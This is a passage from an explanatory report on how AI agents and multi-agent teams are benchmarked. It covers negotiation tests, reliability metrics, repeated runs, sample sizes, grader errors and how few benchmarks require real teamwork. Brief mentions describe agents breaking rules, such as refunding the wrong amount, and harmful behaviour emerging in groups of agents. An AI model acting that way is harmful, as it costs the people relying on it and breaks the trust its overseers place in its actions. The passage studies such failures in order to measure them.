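Claude won 66% of its games as the buyer and Gemini 1.5 Pro won 63%, and both did about equally well as buyers and as sellers. But win rates differed less from model to model when the models were buyers than when they were sellers. A test that ran the models only as sellers would therefore exaggerate how much the choice of model matters to a buyer.

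*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (November 2026) also keeps the two sides separate. It tested nine language models as carriers, which sell transport, and as shippers, which buy it. Each model negotiated for 40 days in each role and faced the same fixed set of programmed rivals and trading partners. This makes the models easier to compare, but the results may not apply to a market where the other side also uses language models.

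Even with the seats fixed, the negotiation's details can change which model looks best. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated an earlier benchmark and found that Mistral-Small was competitive in two of its games but scored comparatively poorly in a third. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the original study's baseline results, and they question whether any single negotiation game can represent general negotiating ability.

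## What benchmark scores show about reliability

A score on one negotiation game doesn't measure general negotiating ability, and any other published score has similar limits. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of Gemini 3 Flash agents completed 52% of 100 tasks in a role-playing game. A reader can conclude that this model completes roughly half of tasks like these when it uses the same harness and prompts and its teammates run the same model. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 62%.

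Readers can't tell from the score whether a second run would complete the same 52 tasks, so pass^8 could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.52. They also can't tell how the system would perform with reworded instructions or with teammates running another model.

### Collaboration and competition in one benchmark

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to cover both collaborative and competitive tasks. In four of its scenarios, the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building structures in Minecraft, finding the causes of database errors, or writing software. In the other two, Werewolf and bargaining, their goals conflict. The table shows the average task scores of five models.

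| Model | Research | Minecraft | Database | Coding | Bargaining | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 59.9 | 72.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 0.2 | 53.0 | 62.1 | 72.1 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0 | 9.2 | 28.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 36.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.2 | 5.1 | 45.0 | 55.5 | 71.7 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.1 | 33.6 | 45.0 | 65.1 | 74.5 | 14.1 |

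GPT-4o mini has the highest average score across the six scenarios (52.7), followed by Llama 3.1 70B (48.0). Without Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B would lead by 57.6 to 56.6. The five models' scores span 33 points in Minecraft and less than 3 in bargaining. A language model graded the bargaining, so the narrow range could mean that the models bargain equally well or that the grader gives most games similar scores. In Werewolf, the werewolves always ran on GPT-4o, so the scores measure how well each model's villagers do against that one opponent.

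Zhu and colleagues also measure progress. They divide each task into milestones, and a language model records which ones the team reaches and which agents contributed. For N agents and M milestones, the progress score is

(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N)/(N × M),

where n_j is the number of milestones to which agent j contributed. This formula penalises teams that divide the work. If three agents reach all six milestones and each contributes to two of them, they score 6/18, or 0.33. If all three contribute to every milestone, they score 1, although they have achieved no more. With one contributor per milestone, a team that reaches every milestone scores 1/N, so larger teams score lower. When Zhu and colleagues enlarged research teams from one agent to seven, this score fell, and they attribute the fall to the difficulty of collaborating. The formula alone could have produced it.

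A language model also rates the agents' planning and communication, which gives a separate coordination score. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75 out of 100, but completed almost nothing. To check these ratings, pairs of people rated 60 Werewolf tasks. Zhu and colleagues write that the human and machine averages for communication differ by at most 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but their figures for GPT-4o mini differ by 0.61 (3.61 from people and 3.00 from the machine). That model ranked third of five in the human ratings and joint last in the machine ratings. The coordination score is therefore weak evidence about which of two similar models works better in a team.

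### Counting the actions that contributed

*AgentWorld*, from September 2026, has longer tasks. Teams of 3 to 20 agents get 25 to 55 rounds to finish a job such as forging weapons, which may require miners, a smelter and smiths. Each agent has its own skills, equipment and starting place, and agents can coordinate only by chat. A script written for each task checks whether the team succeeded.

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Across the four main models, they ranged from 50% to 100% on survival tasks, 0% to 60% on construction, 0% to 50% on coordination and 8% to 46% on trading. Construction and coordination are the rarest categories, so each of their rates comes from only a few tasks. A benchmark with more survival tasks and fewer trading ones would probably give the same models much higher overall scores.

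Shu and colleagues also estimate what share of a team's actions helped it succeed. They start a list with the action that completed the task, then work backwards one round at a time. In each round, a language model judges which actions made a listed action possible, and they add those to the list. The score is the number of listed actions divided by the total number of actions, or zero if the task failed. In one crafting task, a lumberjack supplied logs that a woodworker and a wizard needed, and 12 of the team's 27 actions contributed, for a score of 0.44.

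| Model | Tasks completed | Average score, all tasks | Average score, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.63 |

(The last figure for DeepSeek is 0.125 divided by 0.20.)

The 0.320 average includes a zero for every failed task, however close the team came, so Shu and colleagues are too harsh in concluding from it that less than a third of the agents' actions contributed even with the best model. On completed tasks, around 60% of actions contributed with every model. DeepSeek's teams completed tasks much less often than Gemini's, but wasted no more of their effort on the ones they completed.

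The judgments behind the score are fairly stable. A person agreed with the language model judge on 69 of 84 actions, and three judge models ranked the four agent models in the same order. The judge counts actions that helped only slightly, so the scores for completed tasks are closer to an upper limit.

The study's comparison of communication methods shows why methods should be tested on the same tasks. Gemini teams completed 52% of all 100 tasks with ordinary chat, and their score was 60% when one agent could read every message. The 60% may come from a smaller set of tasks, because the scores for most of the alternatives to ordinary chat are multiples of 1/35. That fits a 35-task subset on which ordinary teams completed 54.3%. If the 60% also comes from that subset, the gain is two tasks, from 19 to 21.

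Gemini teams attempted the same subset of tasks three times and completed 54.3% each time. Shu and colleagues rightly caution that equal totals don't mean the teams completed the same tasks each time.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

The most detailed study of agent reliability, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, examines only single agents, so it does not measure how messages, roles or partners affect reliability. The 2026 version tests 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 165 questions of GAIA, a test for general assistants, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

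The study divides reliability into four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** whether five runs of a task have similar outcomes, steps and costs.
- **Robustness:** how much accuracy remains when the researchers reword the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violation is.

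Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide the disasters an agent causes 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the project's results page, reports that every model solved substantially more tasks at least once than it solved every time. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task and vary which one they use.

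Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but they improved less at telling which tasks they would fail. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

Part of the slow progress in consistency may come from the study's formula for outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. If a model's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to zero, and it returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. A model that has begun to solve formerly impossible tasks can therefore look less reliable than its predecessor. Pass^5 doesn't have this problem because it rises with the success rate, from almost zero at 10% to 0.03 at 50% and 0.59 at 90%. Using five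 runs also overstates the consistency of unstable agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but it scores 0.2 on average because some of its five runs agree by chance.

The study used one harness for each benchmark, so a different harness might change the results. The results also apply only to the period tested. Princeton University recommends repeating such tests at regular intervals, because changes in the services around an agent can make it worse without anyone noticing.

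### Repeated runs and rankings

A single run is more likely to pick the wrong winner when the systems' scores overlap more. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 30 runs of every configuration. It compared ten reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and then 12 models, using six sets of tasks that ranged from number puzzles to sonnets. The study did not test teams with assigned roles.

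On HotpotQA, the top strategy outscored its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs. Someone who ran each strategy once would fail to identify the better one nearly a quarter of the time. If run scores follow a bell curve, the top strategy would come out ahead about 90% of the time when three independent runs of each are averaged, and about 95% of the time with five. Those extra runs would show which strategy is better only on these questions. As with the coding agents, setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

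Potatmitis and colleagues also split the variation in individual answers by source. About three quarters came from known factors, mainly the benchmark, the difficulty of the question, and differences in which questions are hard for each system. Only about 1% came from whole runs being better than others. They don't explain the remaining quarter, but much of it is probably variation between reruns of the same question, which largely cancels out in a total score.

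Running a task repeatedly can give a clue to reliability even when the right answer is unknown. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* scores the similarity of two runs by counting the tool names that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run's sequence of tools into the other's, dividing that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Over ten runs of each of 19 tasks, the average similarity was 0.87. When a model's similarity on a task was at least 0.90, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower.

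A tool sequence that varies between runs is a useful warning sign of failure, but a stable one doesn't prove that the agent is right, since it can repeat the same mistake. The correlation between variation and failure is also modest (0.32), and vague requests may explain some of it by making agents both vary their approach and fail. The study recommends monitoring the first two tool calls, because 60% of divergences began there. But the agents averaged only two or three calls on most tasks, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge.

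### Testing a change that can't matter

Developers often measure an agent's contribution by removing it and rerunning the benchmark. The reruns of *CausalOdyssey* show that this can be misleading, since the removed agents could not affect the ranking of diseases. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first.

| Agent removed | With 10 candidate diseases | With 30 candidate diseases |
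|---|---|---|
| Verifier (checks the top diagnosis) | −1.28 | −1.76 |
| Narrator (writes a summary) | +2.40 | +0.80 |
| Interrogator (suggests a test) | +0.80 | +0.16 |

All six differences are rerun variation. The largest, 2.4 points, has a p-value of 0.063, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. Among six comparisons, one such result is unsurprising.

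The study recommends rerunning the unchanged system and reporting the spread in its scores next to any result from removing an agent. It also recommends checking whether the agent can affect the score at all. This check takes no computing time.

These data also show the value of comparing systems on the same cases. In the 30-candidate test without the verifier, the outcome changed for 57 patients. The 1.76-point drop corresponds to a net loss of 11 correct first places, so 34 patients must have lost one and 23 gained one. If changes in either direction are equally likely, the net change has a standard error of √57/624, or 1.2 points. Treating the two runs as separate groups of patients would give a standard error of 2.8 points.

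An overall score can also hide large differences between groups of cases. The full system put the right disease first for 35.3% of all 1,122 patients, and a simple scoring formula with no language model did so for 36.3%. On metabolic diseases the full system scored 43.6% and the formula 27.6%, but on a collection of published case reports the full system scored 27.0% and the formula 53.0%. The near-tie overall therefore depends on how many patients of each kind the benchmark includes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents can also change with the difficulty of the tasks, the software that runs the agents and the judge.

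### How many runs it takes to detect 5 points

Suppose one team truly succeeds 52.5% of the time and another 47.5%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when two teams are equal. If every run is independent and uses a different task, each team needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.525 × 0.475 + 0.475 × 0.525)/0.05² ≈ 1,564 runs.

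The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. Raising that chance to 90% requires about 2,100 runs per team. At 80%, detecting a 10-point difference requires about 390 runs per team, because doubling the difference cuts the number of runs to about a quarter.

Giving both teams the same tasks makes the test more efficient, since a hard task counts against both. With M tasks and N runs per team on each, the variance of the measured difference is

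(δ² + 2w/N)/M.

Here w is the average variance between reruns of the same task, and δ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of one team's advantage over the other. The table uses assumed values of w = 0.10, close to the estimate from *TeamBench*, and δ = 0.20, so the advantage on a given task typically differs from the 5-point average by about 20 points.

| Design | Tasks needed | Runs per team |
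|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each team, one run each | 1,564 | 1,564 |
| Same tasks, one run each | 753 | 753 |
| Same tasks, five runs each | 251 | 1,255 |
| Same tasks, unlimited reruns | 126 | Unlimited |

If the tester can find more tasks, running many tasks once each takes fewer total runs to compare the teams than rerunning a few. With fewer than 126 tasks, no number of reruns is enough to compare the teams on the wider population of tasks. But measuring pass^k still requires repeated runs of each task.

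A company that cares only about a fixed set of 100 recurring jobs can ignore δ, because those jobs are the whole population. Seven runs of each job, or 700 runs per team, would then be enough.

Many benchmarks are too small to reliably detect the differences that readers look for. Under the assumptions in the table, running each of 100 tasks once gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points. Gemini's 32-point lead over DeepSeek in *AgentWorld* exceeds this threshold, but its 7-point lead over Claude Haiku does not.

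*MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for a single agent and four multi-agent systems on 48 business and software tasks, with one run for each combination of system, model and task. On GPT-6 Luna, the best multi-agent system, Meta-Team, completed three tasks and the single agent two, but on DeepSeek-Flash the single agent completed three and Meta-Team two. A difference of one task is too small to support either ranking. The 95% interval for the success rate, given three successes in 48 runs, is about 2% to 17%, so these tasks are clearly very hard for all the systems tested.

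An interval also has to cover the relevant sources of variation. *CausalOdyssey* gives a 95% interval of 10.1 to 15.0 points for its main improvement, calculated by repeatedly resampling the patients, and cautions that the interval leaves out variation between reruns. If reruns vary independently from patient to patient, though, the outcomes of a single run already contain that variation. The interval misses only influences that make a whole run better or worse, such as a change in the provider's software, and only repeated runs can reveal those.

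### Separating reruns, wordings and partners

A developer who wants to know why results vary has to change one thing at a time and repeat each version. Suppose a team attempts one task 20 times with each of five wordings and succeeds about half the time overall. Even if the wording has no effect, the five success rates will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/20), or 11 points. If the observed standard deviation is 15 points, the developer can subtract the variances:

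0.15² − 0.11² ≈ 0.01.

The square root is 0.10, so the estimated effect of wording has a standard deviation of about 10 points. Five wordings are too few for a precise estimate, but the subtraction avoids attributing all 15 points to the wording.

The same method works for partners and opponents, but the number of different partners matters more than the number of games. If an agent's true success rate varies between partners with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its average over five randomly chosen partners has a standard error of at least 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, however many games it plays with each.

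When results are reported by "seed", readers need to check what the seed does, because it can control the random draws in a run or, as in *TeamBench*, generate a new version of the task. If testers record the two kinds of seed separately, they can rerun the same version of a task and then compare versions.

A comparison between a team and a single agent also needs equal computing budgets, or the team may win only because it has more attempts. In *MAC-Bench*, every system had the same token limit on a given task (5, 10 or 15 million, depending on the workload), which covered every model call. But Meta-Team had adapted its teams on separate practice tasks before the test. When partial progress was measured with GPT-6 Luna, Meta-Team met 22.6% of goals and the single agent met 17.7%, and some of that difference may come from the practice. A fuller comparison would count the computing used for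 practice or give the single agent the same practice.

### When the grader is wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that the grader is always right. If it rejects 5% of good results and accepts 10% of bad ones from each of two teams, a real difference of 5 points between them is measured as 0.85 × 5, or 4.25 points, and detecting it takes nearly 40% more runs. Random rejections distort measures of repeated success even more. A team that does every job perfectly would have a measured pass^8 of only 0.95^8, or 0.66.

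A faulty answer key has a different effect because it marks the same correct result wrong every time. An audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on these tasks, and the agents' confidence matched their results better. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that fails a broken task on every run counts as perfectly consistent.

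Some grading rules are a matter of judgment. *CausalOdyssey* counts a diagnosis as correct if it names a closely related disease in the same family, which gives the 35.3% above. Requiring the exact disease reduces the score to 25.6%. Either rule can be reasonable, but scores from the two can't be compared with each other.

Testers can check a grader by giving it work whose quality they already know. Chen and colleagues did this on 12 tasks. Their grader accepted all 12 reference solutions, 12 valid alternatives and 12 repaired versions, and rejected all 36 results to which they had added a fault. Some of these faults were easy to overlook. In one software task, the altered result met all five goals but also changed existing behaviour it should have preserved.

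If the faults resemble real ones, a grader that accepts about 8% of bad work would still have a 5% chance of correctly rejecting all 36 faulty submissions. Agents may also make mistakes that the researchers didn't think of, so people need to check a sample of real submissions too.

### Few tests that require teamwork

A team's score on a popular benchmark may be a poor measure of how well its agents work together. Chen and colleagues examined 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks commonly used to evaluate multi-agent systems. In GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, 98% of the sampled tasks were a single job or mainly a sequence of steps. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had more variety, but only 22% of its sampled tasks clearly contained substantial parts that depended on one another. A developer could raise a team's score on most of these tasks by improving one agent, without improving the team's coordination.

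The reports that companies publish with new models, often called system cards, contain even less evidence. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) found two examples in August 2026: basic multi-agent tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson accepts that testing one agent might reveal the same harmful behaviour that appears in a group, but points out that it can't show how a larger group would develop or what its members could do together.
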